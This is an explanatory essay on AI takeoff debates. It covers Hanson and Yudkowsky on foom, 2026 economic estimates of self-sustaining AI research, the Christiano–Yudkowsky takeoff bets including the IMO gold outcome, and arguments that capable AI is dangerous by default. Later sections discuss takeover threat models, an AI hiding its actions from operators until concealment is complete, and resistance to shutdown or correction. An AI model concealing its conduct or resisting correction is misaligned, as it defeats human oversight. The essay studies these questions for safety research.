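| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.05 | 0.97 years | 0.73 years | 8.6 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 years | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 17 hours | 2 years |

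The last row describes Yudkowsky's engineers, whose speed follows the equation with p = 2. In the last three rows, A becomes infinite at a definite date, but when p is 1.05 that date is 29 years away, and the thousandfold gain arrives only slightly sooner than under ordinary exponential growth. The keyhole is therefore wider than Yudkowsky suggested, because a feedback loop can be strong enough to accelerate by itself and still leave people years to respond.

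### Hanson's objections

Hanson thought the growth mathematics left out too much. In a real economy, dozens of factors change together and several speed one another up, yet "usually it all adds up to exponential growth", with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone can derive infinite growth by choosing two factors that reinforce each other and ignoring diminishing returns and everything else. He said this would happen in reality only if the feedback between those factors were much stronger than all the effects that dampen it.

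Yudkowsky saw steady exponential growth under self-improvement as an unlikely coincidence, while Hanson saw it as the usual result. Growth economics suggests how it could be usual without any coincidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In this kind of model, p can be well below 1 and technology can still grow exponentially, as long as research effort keeps growing. For example, if p is 0.5, output is proportional to the number of researchers, and that number rises by 4% a year, then technology eventually grows by 8% a year.

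This supports Hanson's point that exponential growth is common. It also means past growth is a poor guide to growth once AI systems do the research, because the supply of researchers would then depend on the technology they improve.

Hanson also compared Yudkowsky's theory with history. If changes to the search process matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did, but Hanson found that all three increases were similar in size. He was measuring population and resource use, whereas Yudkowsky cared about the accumulation of ideas and doubted that a hundred times as many farmers had produced a hundred times as much useful thought. He thought farming mattered because it led to writing and specialisation.

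On 10 December 2008 Hanson, now describing Yudkowsky's scenario as taking roughly a week, guessed that it meant "over twenty orders of magnitude growth in its capability, or sixty doublings", which is one every 2.8 hours. He said this was far beyond what most AI researchers or growth economists would expect. Yudkowsky answered that twenty orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected that bringing the AI to its critical point would take some number of years. He estimated a hundredfold to millionfold improvement between that point and nanotechnology, which is about 7 to 20 doublings, and expected more afterwards.

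Yudkowsky said he had never claimed that returns would not diminish, only that they hadn't done so before human intelligence and probably wouldn't for some time after it. This claim is much more modest, but it still requires large returns above the human level. He argued that scientists spend so little of their mental effort on key insights, and so much on red herrings and silly ideas, that fixing this alone would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered this argument with his example of the car bumper.

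### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Five years later, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) restated the problem in terms closer to Hanson's field. Yudkowsky asked about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional mental work an AI gets back when it uses its mental work to get a larger, faster or better-designed brain. He described three broad answers, using k as before.

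If k is less than 1, self-improvement fizzles out. Many computing problems require exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so improvement might grow only as the logarithm of the work invested. With base-2 logarithms, an AI that invests 1,024 units of work gets back 10. If it adds those 10 and invests 1,034 units, it gets back about 10.01. With returns diminishing this sharply, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one copy.

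If k is slightly more than 1, AI systems gradually take over more of the economy's mental work, and growth speeds up until the world economy takes between a month and a year to double. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson hadn't confirmed that this was fair. If k is far above 1, an AI quickly rewrites its own software or obtains much more hardware, and the result is a foom.

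In the nuclear comparison, the delay in the loop also matters as much as its strength. About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's reactor came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without them k was only 0.9946, so the reaction depended on them and grew slowly. If k had reached 1.0006 on prompt neutrons alone, meaning those released immediately by fission, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI is "prompt critical" in Yudkowsky's sense if it can reinvest its gains at once, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

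The evidence Yudkowsky proposed included the evolution of human ancestors, Moore's law (the long-run exponential improvement in computer chips) and the progress of chess programs. Each can be interpreted in more than one way. Michael Vassar, a commenter on the 2008 debate, had observed that people's chess rankings rise steadily with hours of study, while a search program needs exponentially more computing for the same gains. The search program's record supports the view that self-improvement would fizzle out. Yudkowsky thought it reflected only a crude method, since a player who understands the regularities of chess doesn't have to search through so many moves. He also gave a section of the paper to a selection problem with the evolutionary evidence, which is that only a species whose intelligence had kept improving could ask whether returns diminish.

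He wanted each side to write down its return curves and state which ones past observations ruled out. He hoped it might be possible to tell in advance whether self-improvement would fizzle or lead to an intelligence explosion, though he didn't expect anyone to calculate the moment of takeoff the way Fermi had calculated which layer of uranium would start the chain reaction.

### A first estimate

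Cunningham and eight other economists attempted such a calculation in a 2026 paper. They ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would speed up even if the supply of human researchers and computing power stayed fixed. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement", which some people apply to any feedback from AI to AI research and others only to full automation.

Their A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. A affects its own growth through two loops. Past discoveries directly make new ones easier or harder, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find more algorithms. The strength of the second loop is the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%, times the percentage by which discoveries rise when capability rises by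 1%. Adding the strengths of the two loops gives the p of the earlier equation, and acceleration is self-sustaining if p exceeds 1. This condition restates in measurable form Hanson's requirement that the loop must outweigh the damping effects.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI benchmarks. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same pace. AI alone could supply that effort if each additional point made AI research about 15% more productive, because a 4.5-point gain would then nearly double productivity.

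Their rough estimate of the actual productivity gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster, and an experiment by Becker and colleagues that year found that it slowed software developers down. Anthropic's staff later reported that a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, while 15% per point would have produced about a ninefold gain.

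By this estimate AI research isn't yet accelerating on its own, but that conclusion is fragile because both the 9% estimate and the 15% threshold are uncertain. Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The upper end of a METR survey of technical workers was a doubling, which over the same 16 points would be only 4% a point. The threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but the paper also cites an estimate by Anson Ho of ten times a year for the whole training process. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. With the 2.5-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the initial training of the largest models, it rises to about 18%.

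The paper suggests a second way to estimate the missing number, by multiplying the value of greater capability, relative to running more copies of an AI, by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Data from 2023 put the first factor between 0.15 and 0.3. Running AI researchers would then have to take up between half and all of the research budget to reach the threshold. Developers publish almost nothing about this share, though Cunningham and his co-authors think it is still small.

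The disputed quantity now has a usable definition and a provisional estimate, but nobody can say with confidence whether it is above or below 1. Cunningham and his co-authors write that they have "almost no evidence" for how much research effort rises with AI capability, the factor that matters most. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

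### Signs that the loop is getting stronger

The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent gains may well be larger. Cunningham and his co-authors cite two figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, since an AI can write a lot of code that nobody needs. The comparison of decisions is more informative, because people might have expected to remain better than AI at choosing what to try next. However, both figures are Anthropic's assessments of its own product.

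OpenAI's staff are also using much more AI. A chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on it was close to zero in February 2026, around $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guessed that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows that researchers find the systems worth using, or at least that the company lets them spend freely, but it doesn't show how much faster their research went.

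Rapid progress and self-sustaining progress can also look alike. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how the strength of the feedback compares with the rising difficulty of research. In its simplest version, making researchers more productive speeds up progress but doesn't affect whether that progress would sustain itself. A system can also cross the threshold for self-sustaining progress before anyone sees progress accelerate. When organisations share improvements, the whole sector can cross the threshold even if no single organisation would alone, so the first claim in the chain could be true while locality is false.

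### Whether computing power would hold it back

The main argument against a rapid acceleration in 2026 is that AI research requires experiments as well as ideas. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A million automated researchers with the same chips could propose far more experiments than they could run. They would choose better experiments but would still have to wait for the results.

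Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. Gundlach and colleagues found that recent algorithms have improved large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and his co-authors illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. Once efficiency exceeds training compute, further algorithmic discoveries add nothing until the developer gets more chips.

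The first argument against a compute bottleneck is that little is known about how strong it would be. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily research labour can replace experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive. In the METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham list shortages of data, training compute and experiments among the things that could keep an acceleration from lasting, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

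A shortage of chips can also shrink as AI improves, because better AI earns money that pays for more chips. The world's stock of AI chips already grows about 3.3-fold a year. This wider loop could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not, but it would run more slowly, like a chain reaction that depends on Fermi's delayed neutrons, because people must first build the factories and data centres. Local opposition can stop that construction, as it did for at least twenty American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An explosion that depended on construction would take longer and involve many companies, so it would be closer to Hanson's forecast than to the "brain in a basement" scenario.

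Progress could also stall because AI improves only some parts of the process. Suppose two steps each use half the computing needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if it eliminates all the computing in that step, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and his co-authors call the result a growth spurt, and it is essentially what happened to the optimising compiler. They also think AI may improve quickly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster, but slowly at the less tidy work that most of the economy depends on. Such an AI could pass the threshold for self-sustaining research and still be unable to outmanoeuvre a government.

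AI companies could resolve much of this uncertainty. The most direct experiment would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Since that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. They also propose a randomised trial of how a more capable model affects researchers' productivity, and would like companies to publish how much of their research budget they spend on running AI.

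## Whether capabilities would follow trends or break from them

Paul Christiano expected AI to have already transformed the world by the time AI research began to sustain itself, while Eliezer Yudkowsky expected the world to still look much like today's. They argued about this in MIRI's 2021 conversations. The log of their first exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), begins on 14 September with comments Yudkowsky typed while reading an essay by Christiano. Christiano joined him that evening for a live debate.

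### A slightly worse AI, slightly earlier

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. In conversation, Christiano put actual growth at 3 to 4%, which doubles output in roughly twenty years. He described a fast takeoff as one in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

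He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world, bringing almost as much military power and almost as fast growth as the later one would. The profit motive supports both claims. If a company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth someone's while to raise half as much, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and collect enormous profits for six months.

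The answer affects what people should do now. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains that a slow takeoff would give people time to test systems just below human level and to involve governments. In a fast takeoff, safety methods would have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error.

A slow takeoff in this sense would still be the fastest growth in history, and Christiano argued that it would make AI matter sooner, because extraordinary things would happen before superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later too, and so expect the large effects to be further from today. He also said the description of a fast takeoff didn't match his view, since his main forecast was that growth "stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls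 over dead in 3 seconds".

### Small changes with large effects

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would probably come first, but he argued that a design with 95% of the technology might have less than 10% of the effect. He asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value, and which cryptocurrency used nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also argued that an almost-complete version may come too late to serve as a warning, as with Fermi's uranium pile, which was almost critical only an hour before it was critical.

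Yudkowsky's main example, as in his debates with Hanson, was the step from chimpanzees to humans. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the technology in a human brain but much less than 10% of our effect on the environment. Christiano had anticipated this example in his essay. He argued that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for making tools or doing science, so a simple change could make them far better at both. AI developers look for whatever makes their systems useful, so he expected them to find such changes early. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares chimpanzee evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. Sales jump when the company opens one, but only because its managers had neglected something obvious for years.

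Yudkowsky replied that this explains why AI might develop differently from human intelligence, but gives no positive reason to expect a smooth path. He still concluded, as he had on stage in 2011, that a small change in design can make a system capable in many fields at once, and that AI researchers could find such a change. Christiano expected them to find it while their systems were still weak, since designers would accept a slower or more expensive system to get that breadth. Yudkowsky found this "very plausibly true" but insufficient. He argued that a developer who saw the first exciting result could put a hundred times as much computing power into it, and that Christiano's argument did not guarantee that the dangerous version would then be years away.

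Human evolution is only one case, though, and no competitors were searching for the same change in order to sell it. Alexander ended up thinking that nobody should give the comparison much weight.

The two men then argued about self-improvement. Christiano expected AI that was mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that was great at it. Yudkowsky agreed that the mediocre stage would exist, but suggested that it might last a month, or an hour. He repeated his old comparison to a chain reaction near its threshold.

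Christiano replied that if AI at some point made the whole research community, people and machines together, twice as productive, the next doubling might take six months and the one after it three. This is the same shrinking series as in Yudkowsky's old model of engineers who run on their own chips, and it ends in the same explosion, but it starts at a different point. Christiano argued that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, and that a doubling takes about a year at that point. He asked why AI would overtake them only once it could double its capability in ten seconds.

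Yudkowsky doubted that AI progress had a single speed that could be compared. "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" he asked. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how quickly results improve when spending stays constant. Yudkowsky thought the first measure would be "cool to measure", though not obviously relevant to anything important.

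Alexander sided with Christiano on this point. He argued that interns in some laboratories do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for the hardest problems, so there must be levels of ability at which an AI could do two-thirds of AI research. The reports from AI companies in 2026 describe such a stage, in which systems speed up research under human direction. This is evidence against AI jumping directly from useless to superhuman at research. Yudkowsky's suggestion that the stage would be short could still be right, because nobody knows how much of it is left.

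He also thought that another threshold, in an AI's ability to conceal its actions, could produce sudden events even if ability grew smoothly. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to do nothing suspicious, since they would catch it, but one that can hide everything can act. A small gain in concealment would then completely change the AI's behaviour.

### Investors and regulators

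Christiano's forecast depends on investors seeing the opportunity and paying for the intermediate systems. He used the same idea to explain AlphaGo, which Yudkowsky regarded as a break in the trend. Individual programmers had written the leading Go programs until a large laboratory took an interest, and it is easy to improve something when people have spent little on it. He put spending in 2021 at about $10 billion a year on AI research and about $100 billion on computer hardware research. He expected something more like trillions before a takeoff. Anyone hoping to repeat AlphaGo would then be competing with an industry that had already tried all the cheap improvements.

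Yudkowsky thought this assumed a world without secrets, the investor Peter Thiel's term for discoverable facts that few people know yet. The Wright brothers' project was a tiny part of spending on transport, and the first atomic pile was a tiny part of military research. If markets and governments reliably paid for promising ideas in advance, he said, factories for mRNA vaccines would have been ready before Covid-19. Even if a trillion dollars went into AI, the system that ended the world could still be "a weird prototype off to one side". Christiano found this unlikely because developers use much the same methods for everything, so an improvement in general problem-solving would also improve the products they already sell.

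Christiano and Yudkowsky briefly tested the idea on Nvidia, which by Christiano's estimate was selling its AI chips at about ten times their cost. Yudkowsky said this didn't look like a world in which competitors close every gap. Christiano answered that Nvidia's lead had not been worth challenging while it sold few such chips, and he predicted that the markup would not last. He said he had just lost a similar bet, since his shares in other chip companies had risen 50% over the previous year while Nvidia's had risen 70%. Nvidia has since become one of the most valuable companies in the world, which suggests that even a very profitable lead can survive for years. But the episode also counts against Yudkowsky's view, since investors did notice where AI was going.

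Yudkowsky's other reason for expecting little economic warning was regulation. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day but then spent years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that cut the design time to an hour would add almost nothing to economic output. Planning law would hinder the building of better houses, and regulators might not approve self-driving cars until after the world had ended. He thought people had built "an economy which rejects improvement based on small amounts of cleverness". Bitcoin was his example of an invention clever enough to get around the rules.

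Christiano replied that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, and power lines without much permission. Some countries might refuse to build them, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would. He also argued that AI could have large effects without every business adopting it. Google was already about 1% of the American economy, and in his scenario Google and companies like it would reach 10 or 20%.

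### The search for a question

By the end of the evening, Christiano had learned that Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to appear from nowhere with a model that earned vast sums, though he thought someone might do so with a model that could end the world. Income had been the obvious way to settle whether progress was jumping, but it no longer distinguished their views. The table shows what happened to the main questions they tried.

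| Proposed question | Christiano's forecast | Yudkowsky's forecast | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| How income from Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, will develop | A quick rise to something under $10 million a year, then doubling every year | Neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap in two would greatly surprise him | Income might not follow usefulness, and Yudkowsky had no curve of his own to defend |
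| Whether the world economy will grow 10% in one year before an AI catastrophe | Very likely | Hard to achieve, though not impossible | Yudkowsky could collect only when the catastrophe came |
| Whether performance will jump as models get larger | No large jumps | The decisive system might first excel at tasks few people were testing | Good graphs were scarce, and his system needn't show up on them |
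| Whether AI will automate AI research gradually | Yes, before any catastrophe | AI doing all the research sounded like something from after the end of the world | They had no agreed measure of research progress |

Each man said what would shift his view. Yudkowsky said that if AI became widespread enough to produce 10% growth, he would be fairly comfortable agreeing that Christiano's forecast was starting to come true. Christiano said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. He also said he would have been wrong if the world were transformed beyond recognition by 2025, or if AI never doubled the pace of research.

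None of these was a double crux. Yudkowsky's view allowed for 10% growth, so seeing it wouldn't have refuted him, and Christiano would have learned little from its absence until very late. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander sums up the difficulty by saying that both men expected steady growth, but Yudkowsky expected it to last only until everyone suddenly died. Christiano was willing to accept that their disagreement might have no observable consequences before the end, but he said that in that case Yudkowsky shouldn't claim past events had proved him right.

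Ajeya Cotra joined them for two more conversations that month. According to MIRI, they discussed why to expect early prototypes to have little effect, and whether scale or architecture matters more in AI systems and brains. Carl Shulman and Yudkowsky discussed the economic effects of AI, as well as scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it. Alexander reports that after the debate, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave Christiano's slow takeoff a 69% chance, about four points lower than before.

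Christiano and Yudkowsky didn't find an event that they gave different odds, and that would be settled by a set date, until November. By then Yudkowsky had named several things he thought more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, such as a $10 trillion training run or programmers of ordinary ability earning $10 million a year. Christiano didn't expect the programmers either, and he thought people would have to face the danger from AI before anyone spent $10 trillion on a model. He did offer a bet, at a 25% chance, that automation would make the economy grow by more than 10% in each of four consecutive years before 2045. Four years of 10% growth raise output by only 46%, so this would require much less growth than a slow takeoff. Even so, he couldn't find a satisfying rule for when Yudkowsky would win.

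### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The event they found was an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school pupils. Yudkowsky gave a probability of "at least 16%" that someone would win the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold. When he saw that the challenge required developers to publish their system before the contest, he restated his forecast as a ">16% probability of the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

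Christiano first gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) from 2022 to 2025, then wrote, "Maybe I'll go 8% on 'gets gold' instead". In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he recorded his own probability of gold as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%, for an AI built before the contest and working under its time limits. He later treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. Both thought gold was less likely than not. They bet no money, only what Christiano called epistemic credit, meaning how far people should trust each man's judgement afterwards.

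Google DeepMind came close to gold in 2024 with 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score, though its system took longer than contestants are allowed. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) recounts that both companies used general-purpose language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and that both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's. OpenAI said its model had kept to the contestants' time limits and had no tools or internet access.

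The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results with those of human contestants when the conditions are unclear, because a team of pupils would also do much better if they could work on every problem together and let their leader submit only the best answer. His objection matters most for ranking companies' models against each other, and less for the bet, because Christiano had set out in advance which kinds of help he would allow. In a comment on the betting site Manifold, under *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he accepted systems that generate many candidate proofs, so long as they select one automatically and finish in time.

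The same comment addressed an ambiguity in the bet's deadline. Christiano had forecast an AI that existed before the 2025 Olympiad, while Yudkowsky had said the end of that year. The July results made the difference unimportant. A commenter under the original post reports that the Manifold market resolved to "yes" and that Christiano confirmed the outcome.

Christiano had already attributed part of his error to overestimating the difficulty of tasks in his own field, which he called a classic mistake. He had thought gold was far out of reach until he looked at actual problems and medal thresholds. (He had attended the Olympiad in 2008, according to another commenter.) But he thought the larger reason was that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations. He had also pictured the winner as a more traditional theorem-proving program that had a lucky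 year with easy problems. He had considered it very unlikely that a language model would solve hard problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

### What one bit is worth

Yudkowsky gave gold a 16% probability and Christiano gave it 8%, so when it happened, anyone comparing the two forecasters should have doubled their odds in Yudkowsky's favour, which amounts to one bit of evidence (log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1).

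Take someone who had started at odds of 1 to 4, giving Yudkowsky's view a 20% chance of being the better guide and Christiano's 80%. Gold changes the odds to

(1/4) × (0.16/0.08) = 1/2,

or 1 to 2, which is a 33% chance for Yudkowsky's view. If no AI had won gold, the factor would have been 0.84/0.92, or about 0.91, and his 20% would have fallen only to about 18.6%. That is roughly an eighth of a bit for Christiano. He stood to gain little and lose more because gold was the outcome that neither man expected. Even after losing, he remains the better guide for this reader, who would need another independent result of the same strength to reach even odds.

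A one-bit update, which doubles the odds, is probably too large, because each forecast reflected at most a few hours' thought about a contest and Yudkowsky's theory of takeoff doesn't imply the 16% forecast. A commenter suggested multiplying the odds by about 1.05 instead, which would move the reader from 20% to just under 21%. Christiano agreed that not updating much would be reasonable, and moved his remark about doubling Yudkowsky's weight to a footnote.

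He had been more willing to change his view of takeoff if an AI won gold. He wrote that a win might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on bursts of engineering effort than on smooth scaling. If AI won gold in only some years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, his estimate would rise by less. That condition became relevant in 2025, when the winning models failed on problem 6, which is usually the hardest under his rule.

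Christiano also listed reasons why the bet was a poor test of the larger dispute. Theorem proving had no trend to extrapolate, had attracted little investment and had little economic value, so his argument about crowded, profitable fields didn't apply to it. The research organisation Epoch AI found in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five problems AI solved in that year's contest were no harder than ones it could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. With a different set of problems, the same models could have won a different medal.

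### Smooth measures and sudden abilities

The Olympiad scores show how one result can look gradual when measured in points and abrupt when judged by whether AI can win gold. From 2024 to 2025 the best AI score rose by seven points, the value of one problem. That was a step of ordinary size, but it raised the medal from silver to gold, which traders on prediction markets had thought unlikely that year.

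A version of this argument had already arisen over language models under Alexander's article, where a commenter named Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern answered that the trend could easily have stopped, as earlier methods for playing Go had stalled, and that nobody could have predicted the new abilities from the graph. No particular perplexity score marks the point where a model stops being a toy and becomes useful. Yudkowsky called it a shell game to cite a smooth trend with no known connection to the abilities people care about. Christiano said he would gladly forecast those abilities directly, measured by the jobs AI does or what people pay for it, and invited Yudkowsky to suggest a better measure.

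Task length is a newer candidate, and it is closer to what people care about than perplexity is. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's Olympiad team, ordered four mathematical tests by how long their problems take the best human solvers: about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes, with the Olympiad last. By this account, AI mathematics progressed in steady tenfold steps, as one would expect on Christiano's view. But a trend that looks smooth in hindsight can still surprise specialists. When Wei's doctoral adviser asked him in 2021 to forecast progress up to July 2025, Wei predicted a score of 30% on the second of these tests and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

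METR also tracks AI progress by how long the tasks that AI can complete take skilled people. Once a system can do nearly everything in the test set, nobody can tell from this measure how much more it could do. The measure also doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's objection, because a straight trend line doesn't show at what task length an AI could run a research programme alone or hide its plans.

Coding assistants are a better test of the disagreement than the Olympiad because companies have invested heavily in them. In 2021 Christiano called Codex an impressive demonstration that was "still not useful". He predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", and expected them to speed up programming greatly before any catastrophe. The 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down, and the following year Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity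 gain. Both results fit the order he predicted. But four years of little measurable benefit followed by a large gain in about one year also looks like a threshold. If the staff overestimated their gain, the change was more gradual.

Christiano was also right that investment would rise enormously before any takeoff, as the rapid growth in the stock of AI chips shows. Today's frontier systems are recognisable descendants of the ones he was discussing, and no prototype from an obscure corner of the field has overtaken them. Yudkowsky had thought it imaginable that the heavily funded mainstream of AI development would lead to dangerous AI, and he expected sudden and fatal behaviour even in that case.

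Economic output has so far matched Yudkowsky's forecast, but almost anyone would have predicted the same for these years. By late 2026 the world economy had come nowhere near doubling in four years. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore hasn't begun, and it is too early to tell whether takeoff will be slow or fast by his definition.

Continuous progress might not produce a slow takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Progress in the model is continuous but steep, and Alexander compares it to skiing down Mount Everest. Suppose an AI that could double world output within a year arrived in 2031. For the takeoff to count as slow by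 Christiano's definition, the economy would have to grow by about 19% a year from 2027, so businesses would have to adopt weaker systems almost as soon as developers released them. If adoption took longer, the takeoff would be fast even if Christiano were right that each AI is only slightly better than the last.

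## Whether highly capable AI would be dangerous by default

A takeoff, fast or slow, leads to a takeover only if the AI pursues goals that conflict with human interests. This is the third claim in the chain, and MIRI's 2021 conversations began with it. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed it on 5 and 8 September, with Soares moderating, and Shah discussed it with Yudkowsky in November. All four thought that a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goal would be catastrophic, but they disagreed about how likely developers were to build one by accident.

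Yudkowsky argued that highly capable AI would be dangerous by default. He thought the first methods that produced a very capable AI would probably produce a dangerous one, and he expected little time to find better methods. He thought a safe superintelligence was possible, but that nobody yet knew how to build one. He said that anyone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could do it, and could even make the AI believe that two plus two is five.

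### Power, search and resistance

He began by arguing that, in the best case he could imagine, the period when only a few organisations had AI that could scale to dangerous levels would last between three months and two years. After that, too many would have it, and one of them would increase its AI's power until the AI destroyed the world. He concluded that someone had to use the early period for a pivotal act that would prevent this.

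His example was to build self-replicating machines on the scale of molecules and have them melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He used it to show how much power a pivotal act requires, not to recommend it. The act he had in mind would be easier to carry out safely but was just as far outside normal politics. He said that if people could perform a pivotal act without advanced AI, they could do it now, and he knew of no such act. On this view, any AI powerful enough to help would also be dangerous.

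The next premise is that an AI can find such a powerful plan only by searching for one that works. Yudkowsky called this consequentialism, meaning choosing actions by searching for those that bring about a given outcome. The moral theory of the same name is a separate idea. The search needn't involve conscious deliberation. A cat moves its legs differently in every chase and still catches the mouse, because evolution and experience have adjusted many parts of its brain towards that result. A developer could try to replace the search with a rule for each situation, but the world is so complicated that an effective list of rules would be unmanageably long.

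The last step in the argument is that a strong search for plans brings resistance to correction. Soares compared a good plan to a laser, because its parts work together as a laser's light waves move in step. In a bad plan, the parts work against each other. For example, someone who trades five oranges for two apples, and then the two apples for four oranges, has lost an orange for nothing. A plan that reliably reaches a distant target also needs ways to get past obstacles, just as a laser beam would have to be refocused in fog and redirected around mirrors. People who try to switch the AI off or change its goal are obstacles too, like the fog and the mirrors. Developers want a system that overcomes every obstacle except those two, which Soares thought a very unnatural thing to ask for.

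Yudkowsky calls the missing property corrigibility. A corrigible AI doesn't resist when people correct it or shut it down, even if they made mistakes in building it. MIRI had tried for years to describe an ideal decision-maker with this property. According to Soares in Shah and Yudkowsky, each attempt created a new problem, such as an AI with a reason to persuade people to switch it off, or one that would accept absurd odds when betting that they wouldn't switch it off. These failures are decent evidence that corrigibility is hard to combine with perfectly consistent pursuit of a goal, but weaker evidence about real systems, which are trained and aren't perfectly consistent.

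### Narrower and less driven systems

Ngo thought an AI could understand the world much better than people do while having much less drive to change it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could already do some reasoning and showed very little drive. He argued that humans seek power partly because their ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and compete within a tribe. The genome also carries little knowledge, so every child has to learn about the world again, which favours general and flexible minds. A neural network that answers scientific questions develops under different conditions.

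Yudkowsky agreed with much of this and conceded that developers could plausibly build a superhuman prover of mathematical theorems that had no wider aims. He said that if one machine-checkable proof would save the world, he would drop everything else to work on it. But he couldn't think of a pivotal act that consisted only of mathematics. He considered science more dangerous because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments, which means searching for actions with particular effects. Ngo replied that such abilities come in degrees. An AI that analyses old data from a particle collider needs far less understanding of how to influence the world than a chief executive does. Yudkowsky accepted that this would be safer, but again saw no pivotal act that such an AI could perform.

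He also argued that abilities are hard to separate. A system trained to drive red cars very well will also be able to drive blue ones. Evolution rewarded people for chipping flint axes and outwitting their neighbours, and the brains that resulted could also build nuclear reactors. This is a good argument that an AI trained for science could end up able to manipulate people. It bears less on whether the AI would try to, and Ngo's point about human history was largely about motives.

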